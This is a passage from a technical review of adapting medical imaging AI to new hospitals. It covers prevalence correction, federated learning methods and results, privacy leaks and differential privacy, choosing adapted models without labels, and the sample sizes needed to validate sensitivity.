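| Share of dividing cells | Old threshold | Same share flagged as before | Matched to the large model |
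|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Alignment of this kind helped while the share stayed the same. When it changed, alignment did worse than no correction.

For the last column, both models score the same unlabelled cells from the new scanner. The program adds one number $b$ to the small model's weighted sum $z$ for every cell and chooses $b$ so that the scores $1/(1+e^{-(z+b)})$ agree as closely as possible with the large model's. This uses the large model's scores to estimate how common dividing cells are on the new scanner. Five unlabelled images, or about 150 cells, were enough to bring the F1 within 0.005 of what a threshold chosen with labels would give.

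Gao and colleagues also tested standard estimators of the disease rate, which are related to the formula that works backwards from the share of patients flagged. They performed badly. On one scanner, the small model flagged 21% of cells when 35% were dividing, and the estimates were only 4 to 9%. The scanner had lowered the model's scores, and the estimators counted this as a drop in the number of dividing cells. Correcting the model with these estimates reduced F1 to between 0.52 and 0.55, from 0.73 without correction.

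The best method depended on the number of images. With a single image, matching to the large model worked better than recomputing the normalisation statistics. With five or more, combining the two worked better than either alone for networks with batch normalisation, and raised F1 to 0.78. Adding Tent improved F1 by less than 0.01. Retraining on the unlabelled images gave an F1 of 0.79, so most of the benefit came without retraining.

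The approach depends on a large model that already performs well on images from the new scanner. With UNI, matching raised F1 only from 0.716 to 0.720, because UNI's own threshold was poor. The evidence also covers only one organ and three scanners, and the researchers varied prevalence by resampling, which doesn't change how the cells look. In a real outbreak or a new clinic, the disease may look different as well as being more common.

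## Training across hospitals without pooling images

The methods so far reuse an existing model or image collection. For a rare disease there may be no suitable one, so hospitals may have to train a model together through federated learning, in which they exchange model weights instead of images.

### One round of federated averaging

In the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), a coordinating server holds the model but no images. Each round has four steps:

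1. The server sends the current weights $\theta_t$ to every hospital.
2. Hospital $k$ continues training on its own $n_k$ labelled cases, often for a single pass through them, and arrives at new weights $\theta_k$.
3. Each hospital sends its $\theta_k$ back.
4. The server averages the weights, giving hospitals with more cases more influence:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\theta_k, \qquad N = \sum_k n_k.$$

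If a hospital with 300 cases ends the round with one of its weights at 0.8, and a hospital with 100 cases ends with the same weight at 0.4, the new value is 0.7, because the average is weighted by number of cases. *Federated CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis* (Bhalla, Dueñas Gaviria and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 18.9 million weights whose training needed only modest traffic, at 144 MB per hospital per round, or under 6 GB for 40 rounds.

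If each hospital took one gradient step on all its cases before averaging, the result would match a step on the pooled images, because the gradient of the pooled loss is the same weighted average. To save communication, hospitals take many steps between averages, and their weights move apart, which is known as client drift. Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, saw performance drop abruptly when hospitals trained for more than one pass over their data between averages.

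### Why an average can suit neither hospital

In a simple example, two hospitals have equal numbers of patients, and a model has one adjustable number, the brightness above which it reports a tumour. Hospital B's scanner makes everything brighter.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of healthy tissue | 1 | 5 |
| Brightness of tumour | 3 | 7 |
| Threshold after local training | 2 | 6 |
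| Effect of the averaged threshold, 4 | Misses every tumour | Flags every healthy patient |

More rounds don't help, because training from a threshold of 4 lowers it at A and raises it by the same amount at B, and the average returns to 4. If A has nine times as many patients as B, the average weighted by size is 2.4, which classifies everyone at A correctly but flags everyone at B. Weighting by size can therefore leave the smaller hospital with all the errors.

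Real networks have millions of weights and can often find a rule that works at both hospitals, but they can fail in much the same way. Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict from CT whether pancreatic cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 546 patients from Bonn, Berlin and Göttingen. The FedAvg model predicted spread in nearly every patient. Its balanced accuracy was 0.461, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while a model trained on the pooled scans reached 0.601.

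### Keeping part of the model local

One remedy, FedBN, has each hospital keep its own normalisation layers while the server averages everything else. In the example above, A would subtract its mean brightness of 2 and B its mean of 6. Tumours would then have a value of +1 and healthy tissue −1 at both hospitals, so they could share a threshold of 0. FedBN suits differences between scanners, but it doesn't always work. In the pancreatic study it failed in the opposite direction from FedAvg and flagged only 7% of the patients whose cancer had spread.

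FedProx, another variant, limits client drift by adding a penalty to each hospital's loss:

$$L_k(\theta) + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_t \rVert^2.$$

The penalty grows as the hospital's weights move further from the shared ones. The penalty makes training steadier, but the hospitals still share one model, and its threshold in the example would still be 4.

Personalised methods give up the idea of one model for all. The hospitals may share the early layers while each keeps its own last layer. With a method called Ditto, each hospital trains a complete second model $v_k$ on

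$$L_k(v_k) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - \theta \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the shared model. With $\lambda$ at zero, the hospital trains purely on its own cases, and a very large $\lambda$ gives it the shared model. A hospital with few cases should therefore use a larger $\lambda$. It could also fine-tune the shared model once at the end, but Hindawi and colleagues warn that this can erase what the model learned from the other hospitals.

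The server can also change how much each hospital influences the shared model. Bhalla and colleagues lowered a hospital's influence when its last layer pointed in a different direction from the shared model's, and balanced accuracy rose to 0.587. But the test set had only about 110 patients, and at Berlin the new model scored 0.418, still worse than guessing. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) compared such schemes in a competition that simulated a federation of 23 sites. The leading teams set each site's influence by combining dataset size with other measures, such as how far the site's weights were from the average. Most of them also trained on only some of the sites in each round, which was faster and did not reduce accuracy.

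All these methods need labels at every hospital. Federated domain adaptation allows some hospitals to have only unlabelled scans. The matching losses described earlier compare features from two hospitals, so in a federated version the hospitals send features, or summaries such as their averages, instead of images. Alternatively, the labelled hospitals send their models, and the unlabelled one runs them all on its own scans and trains on the predictions they agree on, so no features leave any hospital. Matching can still mislead a model if disease rates differ between hospitals.

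### Merging models trained separately

Federated training needs every site to be online for every round, so one hospital's outage can halt training at all the others. Model merging avoids this because each hospital fine-tunes the same pretrained network on its own and shares the finished weights once.

Plain averaging of finished models is risky because their weights have had longer to diverge. If two weight vectors of equal length lie at an angle $\vartheta$, their average has $\cos(\vartheta/2)$ times that length. This is 87% at 60° and only half at 120°, so the merged layer gives a much weaker signal. Ambekar, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2026), in *The Mean is the Mirage*, measured these angles between networks trained on different kinds of image. The angles were small in the early layers and grew with depth, reaching their largest in the last layer, which each network had learned from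 scratch.

Their remedy is to choose new averaging weights for each batch of unlabelled scans at the new hospital. Every model $k$ reads the batch, and the program computes the average entropy $E_k$ of its predictions. A model's share is

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1/E_k}{\sum_j 1/E_j}.$$

Models with average entropies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 get shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The last layer has separate shares, which are larger for models whose entropy is closer to that of the model that seems most reliable.

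On five medical datasets, with the smaller of two networks, this beat plain averaging by 0.05 to 4.4 percentage points of accuracy, and beat running all the models and averaging their predictions by 0.2 to 2.6 points. In most of the datasets, the domains were categories such as cancer types or CT slice directions rather than hospitals. The exception was a set of eye images from three centres, graded for diabetic damage, where accuracy rose from 49.5% to 52.3%.

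The entropy rule has the same weakness as Tent. A model that confidently labels every tissue tile healthy has very low entropy, so it would get the largest share. Ambekar and colleagues acknowledge that confidence is unreliable when the new images are very different.

### Results from several hospitals

Federated learning gained credibility in medical imaging with a study of glioblastoma, a brain tumour that affects about three people in 100,000. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to outline the tumour on MRI from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. Training started from a model built on 231 public cases, and each site held back a fifth of its own cases for testing. On those test cases, Dice overlap rose by 33% from 0.62 for the tumour core and by 16% from 0.75 for the whole tumour.

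These gains show the value of thousands of extra cases, but not that 71 hospitals are needed. An intermediate model, trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, did about as well as the final model on test cases from outside the federation. A combination of four models, each trained at one of the largest sites on its own data, also did about as well.

Because the study's organisers never saw the images, they could spot wrong outlines only through unusually low scores, sometimes after training had ended. One site had supplied wrong outlines, but this did not noticeably harm the shared model. In the later competition, an organiser inspected 1,201 test cases that sites were able to share and found major errors in 125 of the expert outlines.

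Studies since then have been smaller. Hindawi and colleagues trained a model on 512 MRI cases at three sites to outline multiple sclerosis lesions, using the hospitals' own networks. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues, 2026) connected the university hospitals of Cologne, Essen and Leipzig without opening their firewalls, but used public slides instead of the hospitals' own. *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation* used real X-rays from several hospitals to measure angles of the lower spine, but simulated the network.

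| Task and measure | Hospital's own model | Federated | Pooled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal angle, two hospitals with few images (error) | 11.1° and 16.5° | 5.4° and 6.9° | 5.2° and 7.0° |
| Spinal angle, two hospitals with many images (error) | 5.9° and 6.5° | 5.1° and 4.9° | 6.9° and 6.6° |
| Multiple sclerosis lesions, one site of three (Dice) | 0.88 | 0.80 | Not possible |
| Bowel cancer tissue, three hospitals (Dice) | Lower than federated | 0.754 | 0.719 |

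In the spine study, the hospitals with few images cut their error by at least half, while those with many gained little. In the multiple sclerosis study, the one site that compared the federated model with its own did worse with the federated model, which found more of the lesions (89% against 85%) but raised many more false alarms. The other two sites trained no model of their own, so nobody knows whether they gained.

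The bowel cancer study had only 12 training cases in all, too few to show that federated learning beats pooling, although federated learning appeared to do better. Its most useful finding is that the Leipzig computer, the only one to hold slides from Munich, scored 0.691, while the two that held Cologne slides scored 0.748 and 0.822.

When two hospitals already have decent models, the main benefit of federated training may be a shared model that works at both. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), two centres trained models to outline children's abdominal organs for radiotherapy planning. Each centre's own model did worse at the other centre, but the federated model performed well at both. Its average gain in Dice was only 0.003 to 0.007.

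### What a hospital that took no part gains

Pati and colleagues kept six sites with 590 patients out of training. At those sites, the final model beat the starting one by 27% for the tumour core and 16% for the whole tumour, close to the gains at participating sites. The team published the model, so an outside hospital can get most of the benefit without contributing scans.

Training at more sites doesn't always improve a model's performance at clinics that took no part in the training. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) tested a classifier at 26 such clinics. Its AUC was poor whether it had trained at 10 sites (0.603) or 50 (0.597).

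A single score for many outside hospitals can also mislead. *Cyst-X* (2025), a study of pancreatic cysts, trained on MRI from six centres and tested on the seventh, holding out each centre in turn. When it pooled the test patients from all seven centres, the federated AUC on one type of MRI was 0.62, which rose to 0.78 after it recalibrated each of the seven models on that model's own validation cases. Recalibration normally doesn't change how a model ranks patients, so the gain probably came from putting the seven models' scores on a common scale. At individual centres, the study's AUCs on this type of MRI ranged from 0.51 to 0.88.

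Zenk and colleagues used a federated approach for testing rather than training. They sent 41 brain tumour models, all trained on pooled images, to 32 institutions and tested them on the data there. The best model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions, but it failed badly on some patients, both at institutions that had supplied training images and at others. Setting up the software at all the sites took several weeks.

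#### SCAN

An outside hospital with a few labelled scans can adapt a shared model without any further training. Dhinagar, Pendam and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, tested this on 7,641 brain MRI scans from 67 sites in 12 countries. They trained a model on pairs of scans and short captions from 60 sites, froze it, and tested it at the other seven, using a fifth of the scans at each as labelled examples.

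As in the few-shot test of pathology models, the hospital averages the features of its labelled scans in each class to form a prototype. The final probability for a new scan gives equal weight to the original model's prediction and to one based on the scan's similarity to each prototype.

| Site | Disease | Labelled scans (healthy, ill) | AUC, model as supplied | AUC, with local prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
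| 62 | Alzheimer's | 83, 37 | 0.833 | 0.863 |
| 75 | Alzheimer's | 26, 20 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
| 63 | Stroke | 5, 12 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
| 72 | Epilepsy | 52, 28 | 0.625 | 0.729 |
| 73 | Epilepsy | 12, 9 | 0.508 | 0.762 |
| 68 | Epilepsy | 15, 6 | 0.598 | 0.684 |
| 64 | Epilepsy | 7, 7 | 0.570 | 0.427 |
| Mean | | | 0.710 | 0.757 |

The prototypes helped at four sites, mostly where the original model was weak, and made no difference at the two where it was already good. AUC fell at the site with only seven scans per class, though the drop could be due to chance. A classifier trained on the same few scans did no better on average (0.759).

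Sharing prototypes across sites added little. Giving a site the prototypes of other new sites with the same disease changed its AUC by between −5.6 and +2.0 percentage points. Adding prototypes from the original 60 sites, which summarized thousands of scans, to local prototypes built from a few dozen scans lowered the mean AUC from 0.757 to 0.732.

### What updates and finished models can reveal

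Images never leave the hospital in federated learning, but the weights depend on them, and sometimes an attacker can work backwards. The simplest case is a layer that computes $z = w \cdot f + b$ and a hospital that trains it on a single image. With the usual classification loss, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = (p-y)\,f, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = p-y.$$

Anyone who sees both can divide one by the other and get $f$ exactly. If the layer works directly on pixels, $f$ is the image. A real update combines many images over many steps, so attackers search for images that would have produced a similar update. They tend to recover partial or blurred images, and they recover less as the number of images per update grows.

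A membership attack aims only to determine whether a particular person's scan was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so unusually high confidence suggests that a scan was included. Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis, as it would in the German lymph node study, where everyone had pancreatic cancer. The attack remains possible after training for as long as anyone has a copy of the model. Image-generating models can also memorise training scans and reproduce them.

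Encryption protects weights on their way to the server, but the server can still read them. In secure aggregation, hospitals mask their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum, so the server can compute only the total. With only two hospitals, each can recover the other's update by subtracting its own from the total.

Dhinagar and colleagues tested whether an attacker could identify the scans used to build SCAN's unprotected prototypes by checking which scans lay unusually close to one. Over 14 groups of scans, the attack had an average AUC of 0.524, barely better than guessing, and at a false alarm rate of 10% it identified 10.4% of the scans that had been used. In the most exposed group, the AUC was 0.704. These results are weak evidence about ordinary federated learning, which sends out millions of weights over many rounds, whereas a prototype is a single averaged vector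 of 768 numbers. The team also argued that rebuilding a scan from a prototype would be difficult, but did not try it.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on such leaks. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one patient. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

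$$P[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the published result would have been almost as likely without any one patient's data. At $\varepsilon = 1$, including a patient's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At $\varepsilon = 4$ the factor is 55, and at $\varepsilon = 8$ it is about 3,000. SCAN set $\delta$ at one in 100,000.

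The definition limits every attack, including those not yet invented. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an attacker who accepts 10% false alarms can identify at most about 27% of the members. For the kind of noise SCAN uses, the exact limit is 16%, and the attack identified 12%.

Developers usually reach the guarantee by clipping and noise. For each patient $i$, the program computes the gradient $g_i$ and shortens it if it is longer than a chosen length $C$. It adds up the shortened gradients, adds random noise, and divides by the number of patients $n$:

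$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right).$$

Clipping caps each patient's contribution, and noise proportional to $C$ hides it. Training repeats this at every step, weakening the privacy guarantee each time. SCAN adds noise only once, to the sum of the feature vectors in each class, where each vector has length at most 1.

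#### Why 200 patients pay more than 200,000

The noise added to the sum has to hide one patient, so its size doesn't depend on the number of patients, $n$. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average therefore leaves less noise in a larger dataset. In SCAN, the noise on each of the 768 numbers has a standard deviation of 5.28 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 1.53 for $\varepsilon = 4$. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in the average has a typical length of $5.28\sqrt{768}/n$, or $146/n$, while the average itself has a length of at most 1.

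| Patients in the class | Noise at ε = 4 | Noise at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| 200,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is nearly as large as the largest possible signal for 200 patients, but negligible for 200,000. Having a thousand times more patients reduces the noise a thousandfold, but ordinary sampling error only about 32-fold.

This is a reason to federate, provided the hospitals add their noise jointly. Ten hospitals with 200 patients each could add noise once to their combined total, which leaves noise of 0.07 in the average at $\varepsilon = 1$. If each hospital adds noise to its own total separately, the noise in the average rises to about 0.23.

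#### The measured cost

According to the review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026), Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained networks with differential privacy on chest X-rays and on CT scans for pancreatic cancer. AUC was 0.874 on the X-rays at $\varepsilon = 7.89$ and 0.993 on the CT scans at $\varepsilon = 8$. The review gives no figures for the same networks without privacy, so these results show that useful accuracy is possible but not how much accuracy was lost to the privacy protection. An $\varepsilon$ of 8 is also a weak formal privacy guarantee.

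Other evidence is also encouraging but incomplete. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) cites work on tissue slides in which privately trained models performed nearly as well as unprotected ones. Shi, Li and Cai (2026), in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, describe a 2019 brain tumour study with data from 13 institutions, where privacy protection lowered accuracy but left the model usable. In SCAN, adding protected prototypes at $\varepsilon = 4$ changed AUC at existing sites by at most 0.2 points. This effect is small, but the prototypes had brought little benefit that the noise could remove.

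Clipping and noise should hurt small groups of patients the most. Patients who look unlike the rest tend to produce long gradients, which clipping shortens the most. If common cases have gradients of length 0.5 and rare ones of length 4, a limit of 1 leaves the common cases untouched and cuts the influence of the rare ones by three-quarters. The noise is also the same size for a small group as for a large one. In SCAN's setting, the average for a group of 20 patients at $\varepsilon = 1$ would have noise of length 7, many times the signal.

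No choice of settings removes this conflict entirely. A guarantee of $\varepsilon$ for one patient becomes $3\varepsilon$ for a group of three, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ the trained model can't depend much on whether three patients with an unusual form of a disease were in the data, which means it can't learn much from them. Fahad and colleagues recommend that hospitals using private models monitor accuracy in each subgroup.

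SCAN discards any class whose noisy count is below three times the noise level, or about 16 scans at $\varepsilon = 1$. Eight of the 14 classes at the new sites were smaller than that, and SCAN withheld about half of all prototypes, nearly all from the hospitals with the fewest cases.

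## Choosing and testing an adapted model with few local labels

A hospital adapting a model must choose an algorithm (such as MMD or DANN), a weight λ for the adaptation loss, and a stopping point for training. Each combination produces a different network, and without labelled scans of its own, the hospital cannot score these networks to find the best one.

### Picking a model without labels

In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong and colleagues at Ulm University Medical Center also measured how much accuracy hospitals lose at this step. They studied eleven transfers: five between brain MRI studies, four between chest X-ray collections and two between kinds of eye image. Eight or nine of the ten algorithms suited each transfer, and with three values of λ and 50 saved versions per run, most transfers had 1,350 adapted candidates. Counting repeated runs, the study covered over 80,000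 trained models.

The researchers then applied 13 published rules for choosing a model without target labels. Four rely on labelled source images. The simplest, Source-Risk, picks the model that does best on these images, and others give more weight to source images that resemble the target's. The remaining nine use the model's output on target images. For example, Entropy picks the most confident model, and InfoMax picks one whose predictions are confident but vary between patients.

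With the best rule for each transfer, the selected networks had an average balanced accuracy of 78.2%, against 84.5% for the best candidates. Even 78.2% overstates what a hospital could expect, because the researchers used target labels to find the best rule for each transfer, while a hospital would have to choose one rule in advance. The best single rule, DEV-N, averages 74.2% over the eleven transfers. Entropy averages 54.1%, barely better than guessing. On several transfers it picked networks with a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, the score of a network that gives every patient the same answer.

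The unadapted baseline needs the same care, because it also changes during training and someone must choose which version to keep. The version that does best on target labels averages 79.9%, but a hospital without those labels can't identify it. The version that does best on source images averages 73.8%. Under conditions a hospital could reproduce, adaptation with the best single rule gained less than half a point over no adaptation.

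| How the model was chosen | Target labels used for the choice | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted, best on source images | None | 73.8% |
| Adapted, DEV-N for every transfer | None for the model, but all to find the best rule | 74.2% |
| Average of many adapted models | None | 78.0% |
| Adapted, best rule for each transfer | All, to find the rule | 78.2% |
| Adapted, best on a few labelled images | 25 scans or 5% of images | 79.5% |
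| Unadapted, best on target images | All | 79.9% |
| Adapted, best on target images | All | 84.5% |

To see why the rules failed, the Ulm team computed rank correlations between each rule's scores and the models' true accuracy. A correlation of 1 means the rule ranks the models correctly, 0 means its ranking is unrelated to accuracy, and −1 means its ranking is reversed. For a transfer between two phases of an Alzheimer's study, Source-Risk had a correlation of 0.57 among the models from one algorithm, but −0.04 when the team pooled models from all the algorithms.

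Part of that drop may come from the pool of models compared, which contained only the ten per algorithm that Source-Risk scored highest. Leaving out the poor models makes the rest harder to rank. But the same problem appeared on one of the eye transfers, where a rule called BNM ranked the models of one adversarial algorithm well (0.88) and tended to rank those of a pseudo-labelling algorithm in reverse (−0.42).

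A likely reason is that some rules measure the same quantity that some algorithms train for. A network trained to make confident predictions scores high on a rule that rewards confidence, even if those predictions are wrong. This advantage matters less when comparing candidates from one algorithm, because they all have it.

A hospital could avoid the hardest comparison, between models from different algorithms, by fixing the algorithm in advance. On the five brain MRI transfers, models selected with DEV-N averaged 86.6% when the choice was limited to the brain MRI method AD2A, and 83.1% when it included all algorithms. However, the study took those five transfers from the paper that introduced AD2A, so the advantage may not carry over to other data. On the four X-ray transfers, limiting the choice to an algorithm designed for chest X-rays gained less than one point.

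### Averaging many models or labelling a few scans

Instead of choosing a single model, the Ulm team also tried taking the model that each rule picked within each algorithm and averaging the predictions of all these models. This ensemble averaged 78.0%, nearly the same as the best rule for each transfer, and used no target labels.

The alternative was to label a few randomly chosen target images and keep the candidate that did best on them. The chosen models averaged 74.8% with 5 brain scans, or 1% of the images for the other transfers, and 79.5% with 25 scans or 5% of the images. For a large X-ray collection, 5% can mean hundreds of films.

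The ensemble scored higher than the model chosen with the largest label budget on seven of the eleven transfers, including all five with brain MRI. The model chosen with labels scored higher on all four X-ray transfers. On one of these, from a public COVID-19 X-ray collection to a general collection of lung diseases, the ensemble scored 55.1%, while the model chosen with 5% labels scored 80.5%. Many of the models in that ensemble were worse than guessing, and averaging cannot cancel errors that most of the models share. For one pseudo-labelling algorithm, none of the 13 rules picked a model that scored above 53%.

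Without that transfer, the ensemble would have averaged 80.3% and the labelled choice 79.4%. The labels therefore mainly protected against a severe failure that the hospital could not have predicted. Even this comparison is slightly biased towards labelling, because the team drew the labelled images from the set it used to score the models. For brain MRI, the 25 labelled scans were about a quarter of that set.

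Running more than a hundred networks on every scan takes a lot of computation, so Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to choose just one. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, they again average the predictions of the models selected by the rules, but use the result only as a stand-in for the missing labels. They then choose the candidate whose predictions agree with these stand-in labels most often, averaged over the classes. On seven of the eleven transfers, this gave 84.5%, compared with 81.5% for the best single rule and 90.8% for the best available models. The seven did not include the transfer on which the ensemble collapsed. If most of the selected models are wrong there, the stand-in labels will be wrong too.

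The method also needs a pool of trained models to choose from. Each brain MRI run took 6 to 15 hours on a professional graphics card, so training nine algorithms with three values of λ each would take 1 to 2.5 weeks on one card. The chest X-ray runs took 2 to 5 hours each.

### What 30 or 300 cancers can show

Whichever way a hospital chooses its model, it still has to find out how good the model is. Suppose the model finds 27 of 30 cancers. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 30 patients could easily give 80% or 97%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values compatible with the result. The exact method, which Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, uses for his tables, finds the lower limit $p_L$ by asking how low the true sensitivity could be before 27 or more successes became a 2.5% event:

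$$\sum_{k=27}^{30}\binom{30}{k}\,p_L^{\,k}\,(1-p_L)^{30-k} = 0.025.$$

The upper limit is the sensitivity at which 27 or fewer successes would have the same 2.5% chance. The last column below uses the English screening rate of 9 cancers per 1,000 women.

| Cancers found | 95% interval for sensitivity | Screening examinations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 73.5–97.9% | 3,300 |
| 45 of 50 | 78.2–96.7% | 5,600 |
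| 90 of 100 | 82.4–95.1% | 11,100 |
| 270 of 300 | 86.0–93.2% | 33,300 |

With 30 cancers to test on, the hospital cannot tell an excellent model from one that misses a quarter of cancers. The width of a confidence interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many. An interval ten percentage points wide around a sensitivity of 90% requires 158 ill patients, or 395 patients in total if 40% are ill (Bujang). At the cancer rate seen in screening, finding 158 cancers takes about 17,600 examinations.

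The choice of method for calculating a confidence interval matters less than the number of test cases. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested the common methods on 24 imaging tasks with 19 models each, drawing thousands of simulated test sets from real results. The exact intervals were somewhat wider than necessary. The Wilson interval performed best in very small samples, but for 27 correct results out of 30 it gives 74.4–96.5%, so using it instead of the exact interval would hardly change a hospital's decision.

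Testing a model that outlines structures takes fewer cases than testing a classifier, because each scan yields a graded Dice score instead of a right or wrong answer. André and colleagues found that a confidence interval 0.1 wide typically took about 50 cases for outlining and about 250 for classification. A width of 0.05 took about 250 cases for average Dice and about 1,000 for balanced accuracy. Even 1,000 cases were too few for AUC. Most of the unreliable intervals for classification came from test sets in which one class was much rarer than the other, as in screening.

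#### Detecting a fall from 90% to 80%

A hospital may only want to know whether sensitivity has dropped since the developer's tests. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of missed cancers. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm if the model misses 7 or more of 30 cancers. This would happen less than 3% of the time if the true sensitivity were still 90%, but only about 40% of the time if it had fallen to 80%. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that sensitivity has not dropped.

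Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real change, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the developer's figure $p_0$ is taken as certain and the true sensitivity is now $p_1$, the number of cancers is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

For 90% and 80% this gives 86 cancers, or 69 if the hospital tests only for a fall. *Gallium-68-labeled fibroblast activation protein inhibitor-46 PET*, a trial of a scan for pancreatic cancer, used this kind of test against a fixed goal. With 60 patients, the trial had a calculated 92.7% chance of showing that sensitivity exceeded 75% if the true sensitivity was 90%. Detecting a difference of 15 points takes far fewer patients than detecting one of 10.

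If the hospital instead wants to compare its old scanner with its new one, both sensitivities are uncertain. The two-group formula, which *Sensitivity, Specificity, Predictive Values, and Accuracy of Three Diagnostic Tests* applied to dental anaesthesia, gives 199 cancers for each scanner. At the screening rate, finding that many would take about 22,000 examinations on each machine.

Comparing two models on the same patients can require fewer labels, because only the patients on whom the models differ provide evidence about which is better. Suppose that of 100 cancers, both models find 78 and both miss 6. The adapted model alone finds 12, and the old model alone finds 4. Measured sensitivity rises from 82% to 90%, but the evidence for that improvement is the 12-to-4 split. Two equally sensitive models would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

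Sensitivity alone is not enough either, since a model that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* describes the standard rule for diagnostic studies, in which researchers set minimum values for sensitivity and specificity beforehand and the test passes only if it exceeds both.

Checking calibration takes even more patients. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) uses a risk model for hospital patients with COVID-19 as an example. Estimating how well the model ranks patients, its average risk and its calibration slope with reasonable precision required 1,056 patients, because the slope needed that many. The model used clinical data instead of images, but the statistics of calibration are the same.

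Many published tests fall short of these numbers. *powerROC* (2025), a free calculator for tests of AUC, notes that many external validations have too few patients and that the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI now requires researchers to justify their sample size. In practice, the number of cases in the archive often determines the sample size. For *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), a test on Iraqi patients, the researchers used every eligible case they had and did not formally calculate a sample size.

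### Why the same cases should not do two jobs

If a hospital uses its few labelled cases both to choose a model and to report its accuracy, the reported accuracy tends to be too high. Suppose all 1,350 candidates are right 80% of the time, and the hospital tests them on 25 labelled scans. Each model has a $0.8^{25}$, or 0.4%, chance of getting all 25 right, so if the models made their mistakes independently, about five would have a perfect score. The hospital would pick one of these and expect 100% accuracy from a model that is right 80% of the time. Real candidates resemble one another, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it.

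Setting a threshold and measuring sensitivity on the same patients also tends to overestimate sensitivity, even with a single model. Suppose a hospital has 20 patients with cancer and sets the threshold so that the model flags 18 of them. Sensitivity on those patients is 90% by construction. On new patients it will be about 86% on average, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%.

Cross-validation lets the hospital reuse cases without this exaggeration when it compares only a few ways of fine-tuning. The hospital divides its labelled patients into five groups, keeping all images from one patient in the same group. It fine-tunes on four groups, scores the fifth, and repeats this until it has scored every patient with a network that did not train on them. If it uses these scores to compare many ways of fine-tuning, the best score will again be too high, so the final test needs patients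 not used in any earlier step.

### Dividing 50 or 200 labels

Steps that fit more parameters need more labels. The table assumes that half the labelled patients are ill. A hospital can arrange this by picking confirmed cases from its archive, then correct the predicted probabilities for prevalence.

| Use of the labels | What the labels determine | With 50 labels | With 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
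| Fine-tuning | From about a thousand numbers to millions | Plausible for outlining, risky for diagnosis | Plausible for the last layer or adapters |
| Selecting | One choice | Among two or three very different models | Among a short list |
| Recalibrating | One or two numbers | A shift of all scores | A shift and a slope |
| Testing | Nothing | Reveals gross failures | Just enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, if all 200 go to the test |

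Recalibrating means replacing the model's weighted sum $z$ with $az+b$ before turning it into a probability. The offset $b$ moves all scores up or down, and the slope $a$ spreads them out or pulls them together. With 50 labels, it is safer to fit only $b$.

Local fine-tuning can also help less than a hospital expects. One of the Ulm team's targets was AIBL, an Australian study with brain scans of 78 people with Alzheimer's disease and 477 healthy people. A network trained from scratch on labelled AIBL scans reached 81.9%, while one trained on 812 scans from another study reached 92.2% without adaptation. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the small number of scans and the imbalance between ill and healthy people caused the lower score. Fine-tuning a pretrained network should work better than training from scratch, but with only a few dozen ill patients it can still make a good model worse.

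A hospital with 50 labels should probably use all of them to test the model it was given, after applying any correction that needs no labels. If the model finds 23 of 25 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 74% to 99%, which is too wide to show that the model is good. But the test can expose serious failures: a model whose sensitivity had dropped to 50% would find 20 or more of the 25 only about once in 500 tries. The NIH network would have failed such a test for oedema at Stanford.

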